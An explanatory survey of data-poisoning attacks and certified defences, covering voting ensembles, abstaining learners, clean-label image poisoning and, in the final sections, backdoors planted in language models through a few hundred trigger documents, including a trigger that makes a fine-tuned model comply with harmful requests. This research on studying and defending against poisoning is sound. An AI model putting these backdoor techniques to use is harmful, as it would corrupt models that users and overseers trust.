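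The block vote from the earlier section still works on this last problem. With η = 0.1 percent and d = 2, its targeted risk is at most 4 percent, so it labels at least 96 percent of instances correctly under any attack. But nobody can certify that any of these labels is correct, because for each x, the true rule could be a short interval around x. The vote would then be wrong about x, which would be one of a few rare exceptions. The bound on targeted risk allows such exceptions, but a certificate for x must rule out that x is one of them.

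For linear separators through the origin in d dimensions, with instances spread evenly over a sphere, the coefficient is at most π√d. The uncertified region is the belt around the true plane described earlier. It extends 2πη radians to either side, which is 3.6 degrees for η = 1 percent. Its share of the sphere grows with d. For η = 1 percent and a large sample, the approximate shares are as follows.

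| Dimensions | Share an attacker can leave uncertified | Upper bound from the disagreement coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 11% |
| 9 | 14% | 19% |
| 100 | 47% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 100% |

The corresponding share for thresholds is 4 percent. Reducing η to 0.1 percent lowers the figure for 1,000 dimensions to about 16 percent.

### Certificates for linear separators

Gao and colleagues had already found that the uncertified share grows with √d when instances are spread evenly over a sphere. Their learner chooses the half-space that disagrees with the fewest training examples and measures the angle between the instance and the half-space's boundary. If the angle is 9 degrees, any half-space that labels the instance differently must be rotated from the chosen one by at least 9 degrees, which changes the labels of at least 5 percent of the sphere. To make the learner prefer such a half-space,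 an adversary has to change about half that share of the examples. The learner therefore certifies the prediction against changes to 2.5 percent of the examples, less an allowance for sampling error.

This is a stability certificate, so it guarantees only that the prediction won't change. It also requires the instances to be evenly spread, since otherwise the angle doesn't determine how many examples lie between the two planes. Balcan and colleagues' general learner counts disagreements in the actual data, so it works for any distribution. However, each method requires finding the half-space with the fewest disagreements, and no fast way to do this is known in general.

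Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for linear separators under log-concave distributions with equal spread in every direction. It handles malicious noise, where the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples but can use all of them to target one instance.

1. The learner runs the localization algorithm described earlier, which narrows a band around its current plane, and obtains a separator with error of order η.
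2. For these distributions, a small error implies a small angle, so the true plane lies within an angle of order η of the learned one.
3. The learner certifies an instance if no rotation through that angle could move the plane past it. It abstains on instances close to the plane and on those unusually far from the origin, which even a small rotation can affect.

The localization algorithm normally makes random choices, and an adversary who saw those choices could exploit them. Balcan and colleagues therefore use a deterministic version, which needs more labels.

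The uncertified share is of order √d·η, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the growth in Gao and colleagues' result, but holds for a much broader family of distributions, and the certificates guarantee correctness. They are weaker than the general learner's certificates in that they depend on the assumption about the distribution and can fail with a small probability δ over the draw of the data. The bound omits constants that depend on the distribution, so it doesn't give the uncertified share for a particular dataset.

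### Fewer labels and imperfect rules

Labels can be expensive. Balcan and colleagues mention translation into a rare language, where an expert may charge for each label. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which labels to buy for a pool of unlabelled instances. Their active learner fixes η in advance and goes through the pool in order. It keeps all rules that make at most ηn mistakes on the labels bought so far, and buys a new label only if these rules disagree about the instance. The true rule is always among those kept, so the certificates remain valid. The learner also certifies the largest region that any learner can guarantee.

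Up to logarithmic factors, the learner requests on the order of θηn + θd labels, where d is the VC dimension. This is far fewer than n if η and θ are small. The saving shrinks as η grows, because an adversary who can predict the requests may corrupt the first ηn labels requested. If the adversary can't predict them, a randomized version needs a number of labels that doesn't grow with the size of the pool, but its guarantee is weaker. Balcan and colleagues prove that the randomized version certifies the instances on which all rules within a distance of about 5η from the true one agree, while for the first version agreement within about 2η is enough.

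In the agnostic setting, there may be no perfect rule, so the user also supplies ν, an error rate that a good rule could have on the clean sample. The learner now considers all rules with error at most η + ν on the received sample. A certified label agrees with every rule in the class whose error on the clean sample is at most ν, so it can be wrong only where all of these rules are wrong. Balcan and colleagues proved that this learner's certified region is also the largest possible.

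In one version of the earlier coin problem, the coin shows 1 on 45 percent of tosses, an adversary can change 1 percent of them, and ν = 45 percent. The rule that always answers 0 is wrong on at most 46 percent of the received tosses, while the rule that always answers 1 is wrong on at least 54 percent. Only the first rule is within the limit of 46 percent, so the learner certifies the label 0. That label is the best possible prediction, but it is still wrong 45 percent of the time. With a fair coin and ν = 50 percent, both rules stay within the corresponding limit, so the learner abstains.

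### When some rule always disagrees

The main objection to these certificates is that they are useless for very flexible classes. If two rules fit the training data perfectly but label x differently, the learner has to abstain on x even if nobody has tampered with the data. If the class contains every possible rule, the learner abstains on every instance outside the sample.

As Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out, many of the rules that force these abstentions are unnatural. An instance surrounded by positive examples could be a lone negative, but only under a contorted rule. They therefore give each rule a complexity and make the guarantee depend on it. The user supplies the instance x and a number b of false examples to guard against. The learner looks at all rules that disagree with at most b training examples, and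 outputs three things:

- y, the label that the simplest of these rules gives to x;
- c_low, the complexity of that rule;
- c_high, the complexity of the simplest of these rules that gives x a different label.

The label y is correct if at most b training examples are false and the true rule is simpler than c_high. Then the true rule is one of those considered, and it is too simple to be one that labels x differently. If c_low and c_high are equal, the learner abstains. Blum and Saless proved that no learner can certify more instances for a given b and complexity limit.

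On a line, a natural measure of complexity is the number of times that a rule's label changes from left to right. Suppose that the training labels, in order, are

1 0 0 1 1 ? 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0

where the question mark is the test instance. This example is based on one by Blum and Saless, and gives the following certificates.

| False examples allowed (b) | Label | Changes in the simplest rule | Correct if the true rule has fewer changes than |
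|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | Abstains | 1 | – |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all labels are true, a rule must change at least seven times to fit them. Labelling the test instance 0 would add two more changes, because its neighbours on both sides are labelled 1. If two examples may be false, the simplest rule changes only three times, disregarding the lone 0 and the lone 1 further to the right. A user who believes that at most two examples are false and that the true rule changes at most four times can therefore trust the label 1. If seven may be false, all seven examples labelled 1 could be false, and the simplest rule assigns 0 everywhere.

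For independent examples, Blum and Saless calculated how much data the learner needs to certify most instances. Suppose the true rule changes c times. Mark a zone of probability ε/(2c) on each side of every change. If each zone contains at least b + 1 clean examples, a rule with at most b mistakes must label at least one example in every zone correctly. It therefore has to change once near each true change. If it is no more complex than the true rule, it has no changes left for anywhere else, so it can be wrong only inside the zones, which have a total probability of ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, there are enough examples in every zone if

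$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2c}{\varepsilon}\Big(2(b+1)+8\ln\frac{2c}{\delta}\Big)$$

For c = 4, b = 100 and ε = δ = 5 percent, about 39,000 clean examples are enough. The class of all rules on a line has infinite VC dimension, but the number needed depends only on the complexity of the true rule.

Blum and Saless assume that the adversary only adds examples. An adversary who adds at most b examples can't force any extra abstentions, because added examples can only increase a rule's disagreements and so never bring a new rule into consideration. The learner must still guard against b false examples, which can make it abstain even when the adversary does nothing. In the threshold example, the adversary had to change existing examples to force abstentions.

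The approach assumes that the true rule is simple, instead of assuming that it belongs to a small class. The user has to choose a measure of complexity and a limit, and can't confirm from the training data that the true rule's complexity is below that limit.

### Certificates without refitting

The general learner refits its classifier for every test instance, which would be impractical for most uses. Blum and Saless found faster methods for several measures of complexity. To count label changes on a line, the learner goes through the training data once from left to right. For each position and each number of mistakes up to b, it records the fewest changes needed up to that point. It then does the same from right to left. When a test instance arrives, the learner only has to try every way of dividing b mistakes between the two sides, which is 101 combinations for b = 100, regardless of the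 size of the training set.

Another measure works in any number of dimensions and allows every possible rule. It counts a rule as simple at x if x is far from the nearest instance to which the rule gives a different label. Suppose b = 5, the sixth-nearest example labelled 0 is at distance 3 from x, and the sixth-nearest labelled 1 is at distance 1. A rule with at most five mistakes can then give x the label 1 and stay constant up to distance 3, but if it gives x the label 0, it can stay constant only up to distance 1. The learner outputs 1, which is correct if at most five examples are false and the true rule stays constant up to a distance slightly more than 1 from x. The learner only has to sort the training examples by their distance from x.

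A stricter measure requires differently labelled instances to be far apart throughout the dataset, not just near x. The learner links each pair of examples that have different labels and are too close together, then finds the smallest set of examples whose removal would break all the links. Fast matching algorithms solve this problem when there are two labels and can update the answer when a test instance arrives, but the problem is NP-hard with three or more labels. Blum and Saless acknowledge that their guarantees can require a great deal of computation in general.

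### Counting abstentions

Other researchers study a learner's total mistakes and unnecessary abstentions instead of using certificates. In a model that Surbhi Goel and colleagues introduced, instances arrive one at a time over T rounds. Some come from a fixed distribution D and an adversary inserts the others, but the learner can't tell which are which. It predicts or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Wrong predictions always count as errors, while abstentions count only on instances from D.

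Abstention makes some hard classes learnable in this model. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, give a learner for linear classifiers in the plane that makes on the order of T^(2/3) errors over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Blum and colleagues had shown that no learner for this class can resist an adversary who adds unlimited correctly labelled examples to attack one instance. The results are compatible because the new guarantee limits only the total number of errors. It doesn't protect a chosen instance, since an adversary may insert thousands of examples to cause a single mistake.

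Edelman and Goel also proved that the number of errors need only grow with the logarithm of T if the learner knows D, but must grow at least like √T for some class of VC dimension 1 if it doesn't. For a million rounds, the proof uses 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. The instances in each block come from a different set of 1,000 candidates, only one of which has the label 1. One block, chosen at random, contains the genuine data, and the adversary inserts all the others. An abstention is therefore an error with probability 1/1,000. Predicting 0 carries about the same risk until the candidate labelled 1 has appeared, which never happens in over a third of the blocks. The learner thus makes several hundred errors on average, whatever it does. If it knew D, it could identify the genuine block and abstain in all the others.

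These results assume that every label is correct. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels. Its learner uses pairs of rules called brackets, and every rule in the class lies between the lower and upper rule of some bracket. A bracket predicts a label where its two rules agree and abstains elsewhere. In each round the learner follows a randomly chosen bracket, then reduces the weight of all brackets that predicted the wrong label. For linear separators in any fixed dimension, the learner can keep both the abstentions that count and the mistakes in excess of the best rule's to order T^(2/3) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the dimension. Without those factors, that would be 10,000 of each in a million rounds.

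## What has been measured on real data

The theorems above hold for the worst possible data, which may differ greatly from photographs or text. Experiments give results for particular datasets and learners. The earliest measured how often an attack succeeds, and later ones computed certificates that rule out every attack within a budget.

### One altered photograph

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked an image classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They took a neural network already trained to recognize many kinds of objects, froze all its layers except the last, and trained that layer on 900 photographs of each animal. Engineers often do this when they have few examples. The frozen layers turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the last layer acts as a linear separator on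 them.

Suppose the attacker wants the program to take a particular fish, t, for a dog. The attacker picks a photograph b of a dog and looks for an image x that minimizes

$$\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The left-hand term pulls the features towards those of the fish, while the other keeps the picture looking like the original dog. An annotator will therefore label it a dog, which is correct. When the last layer trains on this picture, the separating plane shifts until the picture lies on the dog side, and the fish, whose features are almost the same, tends to end up there too. The attacker has to know the network but not the training photographs.

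Shafahi and colleagues repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test photographs, each time adding one altered picture to a training set of about 1,800. The attack succeeded every time, so the targeted risk on these photographs was 100 percent. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 99.5 percent by an average of 0.2 points and at most 0.4, so the error of every poisoned classifier stayed below 1 percent.

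This program was easy to attack because its last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801). It could fit any labels, so the attack always succeeded. Shafahi and colleagues warn that such a success rate is not possible in general. When they retrained all layers of a smaller network, a single altered picture failed because the early layers adjusted until the network's internal representation of it no longer resembled that of the target.

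One attack used 50 altered pictures per target, each blended with a faint copy of the target. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, where 50 pictures are about 0.1 percent of the training set, it made the network classify 53 percent of randomly chosen aeroplanes as frogs. It succeeded 70 percent of the time against the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

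Later attacks needed less knowledge or worked against more thorough training. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, crafted pictures that also fool networks the attacker has never seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful attacks with correctly labelled pictures on networks trained from scratch. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how each test is set up, according to evidence cited in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022).

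### Accurate learners and false labels

Gao and colleagues let the adversary use false labels and compared several kinds of learner on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They could calculate the effect of the best possible attack on one of these, the nearest-neighbour learner, which finds the K training images most similar to the test image and takes a majority vote of their labels. If K = 201 and the vote is 180 to 21, the adversary has to replace 80 of the 180 to change the result. The number of replacements needed grew almost in proportion to K. With large K, accuracy was still around 80 percent when the adversary could replace 100 examples for each test image, though accuracy on clean data was slightly lower. Deleting examples was a much weaker attack, since the next-nearest image replaces the deleted one and usually has the same label.

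For the other learners, nobody knows an efficient way to find the best attack, so Gao and colleagues used a simple attack that added up to b copies of the test image with the wrong label that the learner ranked highest. The neural networks were more accurate on clean data but lost accuracy faster than the nearest-neighbour learner with large K. A network that fits its training data perfectly also fits the false copies, whereas a nearest-neighbour learner with K = 201 still classifies the image correctly when 100 of its neighbours are false copies, if the other 101 have the right label.

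Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, and a penalty on large weights are two standard ways to stop a network from fitting its data too closely. Both raised accuracy on clean data but made the network do worse under attack. A more effective attack might do more damage, so all these results are upper limits on how well the learners resist, and the ranking of the learners could change.

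Gao and colleagues also proved that the sum of the accuracies under attack at budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on equals the average number of changes an adversary needs to cause an error. For example, if accuracy is 95 percent with no changes, 60 percent with one, 20 percent with two and zero after that, the average is 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 1.75 changes.

### Deep Partition Aggregation in practice

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used the block vote described earlier to give the first certificates for neural networks against an adversary who can insert and delete arbitrary training examples. It reports *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and certifies against a given budget. If certified accuracy is 50 percent, the targeted risk on the test set is at most 50 percent. The bound of order ηd would be useless here because the VC dimension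 of such networks is large enough to push it above 100 percent.

The table shows the largest budget at which certified accuracy is still 50 percent. The traffic sign data come from a German collection with 43 types of sign. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

| Dataset | What the adversary may do | Voters | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Budget | Share of training set |
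|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insert and delete | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | Insert and delete | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert and delete | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert and delete | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 0.01% |
| Traffic signs | Insert and delete | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 0.05% |
| MNIST | Change labels | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1.1% |
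| CIFAR-10 | Change labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 0.8% |
| Traffic signs | Change labels | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 0.4% |

With 3,000 voters on MNIST, each voter is trained on only about 20 images of digits and is right half the time. The vote is right 93 percent of the time because the wrong votes are spread over the nine other digits. Photographs are harder to learn from small samples. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, each is trained on about 50 photographs and is right 23 percent of the time, and the vote gets fewer than half of the test images right even without an attack.

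The same 1,000 voters do far better when the adversary can change only labels. Because the adversary can't change the images, every voter can learn useful features from all 50,000 of them without using labels, and needs only its own 50 labels for the last step. Most of the increase in the budget from 9 to 392 therefore comes from assuming that the images are genuine. That assumption fails when, for example, a seller writes fake reviews, because the seller is adding whole examples.

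The easiest case was telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. A specialized version of the method classified 95.5 percent of test images correctly, and guaranteed that all of those classifications would stay correct even if up to 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels were false.

### Exact certificates against false labels

A certificate based only on the vote count assumes that one corrupted example can flip a vote, which is often far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels each voter can withstand. Suppose five voters split four to one, so an adversary must flip two of the four majority votes to change the result. The vote count alone certifies the prediction against 1 false label. If the two easiest votes to flip take 8 and 11 false labels,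 the adversary needs 19, and the certificate rises to 18.

To find these numbers, they use the fact that a neural network with infinitely wide layers behaves like a much simpler method that compares the test instance with every training example. With labels +1 and −1 and strong enough regularization (a limit on how much a single example can count), the prediction is the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,Q(x,x_i)$$

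where Q measures the similarity between two instances. Reversing a label reverses that example's contribution to the sum. The best attack therefore starts with the largest contribution in favour of the current prediction and continues until the sign changes. If the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, the sum is 7. Reversing one of the 3s leaves 1, and reversing both leaves −5, so the prediction withstands exactly one false label.

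With another strongly regularized learner, a vote among ten models on CIFAR-10 withstood a median of 219 false labels, while a vote among 1,000 models withstood 173. On MNIST, a vote among 12 models withstood 356 and a vote among 1,200 withstood 82. A single model with no vote still certified some CIFAR-10 images against 1,000 false labels, or 2 percent of the training set, whereas counting votes alone among 1,000 models can certify an image against at most 500.

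Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that splitting the data may waste robustness that a learner already has, but more voters helped when regularization was weak. The improvement from 173 to 219 comes from comparing votes that use the same kind of voter, and Levine and Feizi's 1,000 voters had already reached 392 on the same photographs. Comparing 219 with 392 favours the newer method, because its median covers only correctly classified images, while Levine and Feizi count all test images. The results also don't refute Wang and colleagues' conjecture that voting is close to optimal, because the conjecture allows for constant factors and assumes voters that learn from as little data as possible.

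The certificates for these networks are exact only for infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference from the simpler method shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln w)/√w.

### Networks of linked documents

Some datasets are too small to split among voters. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 843 labelled papers from Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers in seven subject classes. When the labels are split among 80 voters, each voter has about ten, and the accuracy of the vote drops to about 40 percent. One graph neural network, which classifies a paper partly by the papers linked to it, reaches 79 percent with all the labels.

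Gosch and colleagues let each voter extend its own small set of labels. The voter first spreads its labels along citation links to neighbouring papers, then trains a network on the result and adds that network's most confident predictions as further labels. Since no voter uses another's labels, a false label still affects only one of them. Across several datasets, this generally restored the vote's accuracy to between 70 and 80 percent. With 80 voters, no certificate can cover more than 40 false labels, which is 4.7 percent of the labels on Cora-ML.

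An adversary might also add or delete links. A classifier that ignores links is immune to this attack and reaches 74 percent accuracy on Cora-ML. A certificate against false links is therefore useful there only if certified accuracy exceeds 74 percent, and even the undefended graph network is only about five points above that. On CiteSeer, another citation network, using the links gains nothing, since the classifier that ignores them is 70.4 percent accurate and the same type of graph network is 67.5 percent accurate. If the adversary can corrupt both labels and links, the smaller datasets support only about ten voters, and the certificates hardly cover even a single change.

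### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) train each model in a set on a separate block of data, then have the models vote on each token. They distinguish *stability*, meaning that the text doesn't change at all, from *validity*, meaning that the adversary can't make the models produce a particular harmful text.

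Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, with 11 votes for "Sorry", 8 for "I" and 1 for "Sure". Moving two votes from "Sorry" to "I" changes the word, so the stability certificate is 1. An adversary who wants "Sure" has to put it ahead of both other words. If ties go against "Sure", the adversary has to move at least seven votes, for example leaving 8 for "Sure" and 6 for each of the others, so the validity certificate is 6.

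Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a small language model, with 100 examples each, to choose among 150 software tools by vote. In the median test case, an adversary would have to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5 percent, to change the result, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 voters. The copies' vote was right in 67 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for the model before this training. This guarantee covers only the 50,000 examples. All the copies started from the same pretrained model, so an adversary who had corrupted its original data could influence every voter. On a single graphics processor, a reply took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the copies in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

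### Pointwise and collective certificates

All the certificates described so far are *pointwise*, meaning that each covers one test instance and assumes the adversary can use the full budget against it. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a *collective* certificate for votes of this kind. It assumes the adversary must choose one corrupted training set for the whole test set, and it bounds how many predictions that choice can change. On a finite test set, pointwise certificates therefore bound the targeted risk, and collective certificates bound the average error.

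A small example shows how the two can differ. Five models vote on five prompts, and the adversary can corrupt one training example, which gives it control of one model. A plus sign means the model voted with the majority.

| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | − | − | 3 to 2 |
| B | − | + | + | + | − | 3 to 2 |
| C | − | − | + | + | + | 3 to 2 |
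| D | + | − | − | + | + | 3 to 2 |
| E | + | + | − | − | + | 3 to 2 |

Every margin is one vote, so an adversary who knows the prompt can change the result by corrupting one model in the majority. The pointwise certificates therefore protect none of the five prompts. An adversary who must choose one model for all five prompts can change only the three results where that model voted with the majority. Corrupting model 1, for example, changes A, D and E but not B and C, where it already voted against the winner. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that two of the five predictions stay the same, but it can't identify them in advance.

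For larger problems, the calculation is an integer program (a search over all choices of which examples to corrupt), which is NP-hard in general. Chen and colleagues reduce the work by dividing the test set into groups and allowing the adversary the full budget for each group. The guarantee remains valid but weakens as the groups shrink, until with groups of one it is the same as the pointwise certificate.

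Ghitu and Wicker compared both kinds on language models trained to follow human preferences between pairs of replies, using 20 voters and groups of 100 prompts. Each table cell gives the share of prompts whose first token is certain to stay the same, with the pointwise figure before the collective one.

| Model | 1 corrupted example | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% / 95.1% | 83.2% / 84.4% | 70.2% / 71.6% | 45.5% / 46.3% |
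| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% / 88.4% | 66.2% / 72.9% | 45.2% / 54.4% | 9.6% / 9.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% / 93.0% | 79.7% / 81.4% | 67.4% / 70.0% | 22.5% / 22.1% |

Using one budget for all prompts raises the figures by at most nine percentage points. Two of the collective figures are slightly lower than the pointwise ones. This can't happen if both calculations are exact and use the same prompts, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

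These small gains don't show that an adversary who knows the prompt is barely stronger than one who doesn't, because the collective certificate assumes that one corrupted example lets the adversary dictate a model's votes on all prompts at once. Real examples are more limited. A false review of one of the fifty little-reviewed products, for instance, gives a model no information about the other 49. The certificate accounts for which models voted with the majority on which prompts, but not for how little a single false example can teach a model.

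Changing the vote-counting rule to a run-off, in which the models vote again between the two leading tokens, helped more. The pointwise share for nine corrupted examples rose to between 42 and 62 percent. These figures concern only the first token. With five corrupted examples, the part of the reply that is certain to stay the same averaged between 1.3 and 2.1 tokens with a simple vote and between 3.2 and 4.5 with a run-off.

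### Is a budget a number or a share?

In the theory, the adversary's budget is a share of the training data. But large language models train on so much text that even a tiny share would be a very large number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models need more poisoned documents to acquire a *backdoor*. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Unlike instance-targeted poisoning, this attack also requires the attacker to place the trigger in the test input.

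Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger and then random tokens. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest.

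The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an already trained model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. But putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

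The number of poisoned examples needed may stay constant because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides no evidence against the false association. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples. When a product keeps receiving honest reviews, the evidence against a false label grows with the dataset, so the poisoned share of the dataset is a better measure than the number of poisoned examples. The number is more suitable for triggers, and perhaps for instances so unusual that additional clean data provide no evidence about them.

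Voting can also protect against backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificates remain valid as long as the trigger alone wouldn't change the vote of models trained on clean data. But certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents takes at least 501 voting models. Splitting the largest model's 260 billion training tokens among them would give each about 520 million. At the ratio Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size.

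Stopping an actual attack may take far fewer voters than certifying against it. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of their preference data, far more than 20 voters can certify against, with backdoors that make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded up to 48.9 percent of the time against a single model, but never more than 5.7 percent of the time against the vote. After the data was split, each voter's share was still about 10 percent poisoned, but each voter trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share for backdoors.
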